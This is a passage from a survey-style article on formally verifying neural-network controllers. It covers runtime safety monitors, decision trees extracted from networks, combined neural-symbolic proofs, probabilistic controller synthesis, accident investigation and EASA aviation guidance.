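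The proof depends only on the monitor, the fallback and the model of the car, so the network can have billions of weights, and its developers can retrain it every week without redoing the proof. This avoids the scaling problems described in the previous section. However, the monitor needs the gap and the closing speed as inputs, and in a camera-based car these come from another network. The proof also covers only safety, so it would hold even for a network that always commanded full acceleration and made the ride very unpleasant.

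König, Marton and colleagues (2026) object in *VESPA* that adding a monitor to a network only moves the verification problem to the monitor, which must itself be provably safe and must stay in place after deployment. That is a fair description, but a monitor that is a one-line formula is much easier to verify than a network. In the MIRI interview, Fisher regards such a monitor as an additional agent that makes high-level decisions about what to permit and block. On that view, a monitored network still has a symbolic layer, though its role is very small.

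Engineers can also use the same formula before deployment. VerSAILLE, developed by Teuber and colleagues, starts from a control rule already proved safe in a logic for continuous motion, then uses network verification tools to prove that the network always obeys it. The symbolic proof covers the physics and unlimited time, so the verifier only has to check the network against the rule, and no rule has to run on board.

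### A tree extracted from the network

Developers can also replace the network with something easier to verify. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) do this with decision trees in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether the gap is under 20 metres, until it reaches an end point (leaf). Each leaf assigns a single action to a box of states, so the verifier has no unstable neurons to handle.

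Their method, VIPER, trains the tree to imitate a network:

1. Run the network and record the states it visits and the actions it takes.
2. Train a tree on these records, sampling most often the states where the worst action would cost the most.
3. Let the tree control the system, record the states it reaches, and label each with the action the network would have taken.
4. Add these to the records, train again, and finally keep the best tree from all the rounds.

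The weighting in step 2 keeps the trees small. When a pole stands nearly upright, pushing the cart either way does little harm, so a tree gains little from using extra nodes to copy the network exactly there. VIPER's trees had fewer than 1,000 nodes, about a tenth as many as an earlier imitation method needed.

Bastani and colleagues proved that the tree never loses on a toy version of the video game Pong. The ball starts in the upper half of the screen, and the proof shows that it always returns there within 40 steps, so the same argument applies indefinitely. Their first attempt produced a counterexample, which they eliminated by making the paddle slightly longer, without changing the controller.

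They also proved that a cart-pole tree keeps its pole up, but only for ten steps and with a linear approximation of the motion. König and colleagues later examined how much such a proof guarantees, using three VIPER trees and three from a newer method, all with near-perfect average scores. Every tree passed verification for ten steps, but none could be proved safe for 200. One of the VIPER trees fails from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states, so an ordinary test of 1,000 runs would have about one chance in 8,000 of exposing the failure.

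Their program then repairs the tree by tracing each violation the verifier finds back ten steps and retraining from the states at that point. On cart-pole, this raised the average number of proved steps from 64 to at least 93, compared with 85 for retraining without the counterexamples. Most runs stopped because the verifier ran out of memory, and no tree reached 200 proved steps. The retrained trees also scored worse, averaging 423 out of 500 instead of 496. On a simpler problem, in which a car has to rock its way out of a valley, 53 of 60 runs ended with a full proof for every starting position.

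Trees therefore avoid the computation needed to analyse a network, but the number of cases still grows over time because the leaves split the set of states into more pieces at each step. In the 2026 competition, CORA's cart-pole proof for a neural controller covered 500 decisions. The proof used a reduced starting set and a different requirement, so the comparison is loose, but it doesn't suggest that trees are easier to verify over long runs.

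The proof applies only to the decision tree, so the tree has to be what controls the aircraft or vehicle. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) measures how often a tree chooses the same action as its network on 20,000 states held back from training. A high score shows that the tree is a good copy, but the proof does not carry over to a deployed network that differs from the tree in even one state.

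### Network and rules in one proof

In the designs described so far, the proof relies on one component or on a division of the state space. *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020) verifies the network and the rules together. Its agents perceive through a network and act by explicit rules. The tool, VENMAS, translates the whole system over a fixed number of steps into a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Those variables record which ReLU nodes are active and which actions the rules select.

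The test system has two aircraft, each with its own copy of VerticalCAS, the climb and descent advisory system from the closed-loop competition. The intruder can now climb or descend as well. The rules describe the pilots, who keep their climb rate if it already complies with the advisory and otherwise pick one of two permitted accelerations. The aircraft start less than 100 feet apart in height, 25 seconds before they lose horizontal separation. Among other things, the tool checks whether the ownship's pilot can choose accelerations that put the aircraft more than 100 feet apart after k seconds, whatever the other pilot does.

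For starting height differences of about 50 and 90 feet, VENMAS took less than ten seconds to check five seconds ahead. For differences of about −30 and 10 feet, it could not finish checking even four seconds ahead within an hour. The rules account for part of the computing time, because two choices per pilot can give four combinations each second, and so up to 1,024 sequences after five seconds. Akintunde and colleagues limit the number of steps because the problem is undecidable without a limit.

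This proof is more complete than the proofs about rational agents because it covers the beliefs as well as the choices based on them. But in the test, the "perception" network reads measured heights and speeds and outputs the advisory. So the network makes the important choice and the rules carry it out, which is the opposite of what Fisher and colleagues recommend. If the network read images, the program would need a formula for the camera.

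### Rules that allow for the network's mistakes

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) separates formal guarantees from probabilistic ones. DeepDECS, presented in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024), combines both kinds of guarantee. It measures how often the perception network makes mistakes and computes rules that work well despite them.

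The main test uses a mobile robot that travels between waypoints and may meet another moving object. At each waypoint, a network predicts whether the robot is on a collision course, and the rules determine whether it waits or goes on. Two checks run alongside the network. The first tests whether its calibrated confidence is at least 0.8, and the second tries to prove that the network is locally robust at that input.

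The checks are useful because predictions that pass them are more often correct. These are the figures for the confidence check alone on 49,000 test cases.

| | Predictions | Collision courses detected | Safe courses recognised | Wrong among "no collision" predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check passed | 28,843 | 93% | 95% | 0.7% |
| Check failed | 20,157 | 89% | 50% | 4.0% |

DeepDECS feeds such rates into a Markov model, a set of states with a probability for each move between them. Each candidate rule sets the probability of waiting for every combination of prediction and check result. The program tries probabilities in steps of 0.1, and the model checker PRISM computes the chance of a collision and the travel time for each rule. From the rules with at least a 90% chance of no collision, the program keeps those with the best trade-offs between safety and time. Using both checks gave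 better trade-offs than using one or none, though still worse than perfect perception would allow. Calinescu and colleagues applied the same method to a system that alerts inattentive drivers, using data from a driving-simulator study.

The proof here relies on a Markov model whose numbers come from tests and past runs, so the guarantee is only as good as those numbers. The model also treats the network's errors as independent each time the robot looks, whereas a real network that misjudges an object once may well misjudge it again a few seconds later. The model covers only one leg of the journey, and a robot with a 90% chance of avoiding a collision on each leg would finish ten legs without one about 35% of the time. Calinescu and colleagues assume that collisions are not catastrophic, which is reasonable for a slow warehouse robot but not for most cars.

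### What an investigator can learn

Fisher and colleagues hold that people often need to know why autonomous software chose an action, as well as what it did, because the software makes its own decisions. Whether a proof can replace an explanation of why the software acted depends on what went wrong.

Suppose a car with a verified network hits the car in front. The theorem rules out this collision if the gap was measured correctly, the brakes delivered at least 3 metres per second squared, and the other listed conditions held. Unless the verifier made an error, one of those conditions failed, and the log may show which. If the network commanded braking at 3 and the car slowed at only 2.2, the brakes were at fault. A rule-based agent's log would show that the agent accelerated because it believed the road was safe, but not why that belief was false. The theorem's list of assumptions is probably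 more useful for investigating this sort of accident.

Suppose the network brakes hard when the road ahead is empty, and the car behind hits the braking car. The theorem about the gap ahead still holds, but it doesn't help explain why the network braked. The log contains only a state and a command. A rule-based agent would have recorded "obstacle ahead", and an investigator could then look for what the camera mistook for an obstacle.

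An engineer with the network can recover some of this. Because a network is a fixed function, anyone can rerun it with one input changed to see whether the decision changes, and a verifier can check this for a whole range of inputs. Katz and colleagues explained the violations of their second ACAS Xu property in roughly this way, attributing them to the networks' strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory. Such tests show what a decision depended on but not its purpose, and with thousands of pixels as input even the dependence is hard to describe.

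Extracted trees are less interpretable than claimed. The multi-agent trees of 2026 have about 1,800 internal nodes per agent at a depth of 15, and the paper presents the variables they test most often, such as the distance to the nearest target, as an "interpretable audit trail". Anyone can read the comparisons behind a single decision, since there are at most 15. But *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that people cannot work through a deep tree themselves, so VIPER's trees are explainable only in the sense that someone can list the rules that applied. Such a list is also not a reason in Fisher's sense, because it contains no goal.

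Designs that keep hand-written rules make it easier to explain the part of the decision that the rules make. A monitor can log each override and the value of h that triggered it. A DeepDECS robot can record that the network predicted no collision, that the check failed, and that it waited because such predictions are wrong 4% of the time. Neither record shows why the network produced its output, and the same limit applies to a rational agent whose beliefs come from a camera.

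There is also a precedent for not requiring reasons. The ACAS Xu table has no goals or beliefs and picks the advisory with the best score, yet according to Damour and colleagues, the authorities have recognised its standardisation. An engineer can trace a score in the table back to the encounter model and the costs that produced it, which nobody can do for a network's weights. Even so, the table is far from an agent that explains itself. The fourth premise therefore looks defensible for a narrow job whose specification covers nearly everything an investigator would ask about. It looks weak for driving, where a car can obey every proved property and still cause an accident.

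### What aviation guidance asks for

Existing aviation software standards assume that engineers write requirements first and can trace each piece of code back to one of them. Trained weights don't fit this assumption because no requirement corresponds to any particular weight. Werner (2025), in *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations*, reports that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) was still developing guidelines for AI-based systems. The guidelines set objectives, and a developer must supply evidence of meeting each one. A joint industry working group of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE has been preparing a matching standard, and *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* sketches arguments for complying with it, using ACAS Xu as the example.

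The regulator EASA appears to consider explanations relevant. It ran a project on neural networks with Daedalean, a company that makes a camera system for spotting other aircraft, and AVweb's *Daedalean and EASA Conclude Second Project* lists the "definition and role of explainability" among the topics. EASA drew on the findings for its first usable guidance, which covers Level 1 applications, those that assist a human. This doesn't settle whether a system needs reasons of the kind Fisher wants, or whether a theorem and a log would be enough.

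Damour and colleagues show where a proof would fit in the argument for a hybrid system. They use an assurance case, a structured argument that links each claim to evidence, with about 120 elements. One claim is that the developers have identified and mitigated the real situations in which the network goes wrong. The verifier's list of failed boxes is evidence that they identified these situations, and the table is evidence that they mitigated them. Other claims, such as that the requirements are right, need other evidence. Because a network is opaque, the team also planned simulations to compare the hybrid system with the original table over whole encounters, even though the table had official recognition and the verifier had checked the network against it.

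A symbolic layer might also be subject to this scrutiny. EASA's definition of artificial intelligence covers technology that produces recommendations or decisions for goals people have set, which is broad enough to include a collision-avoidance system made entirely of rules.
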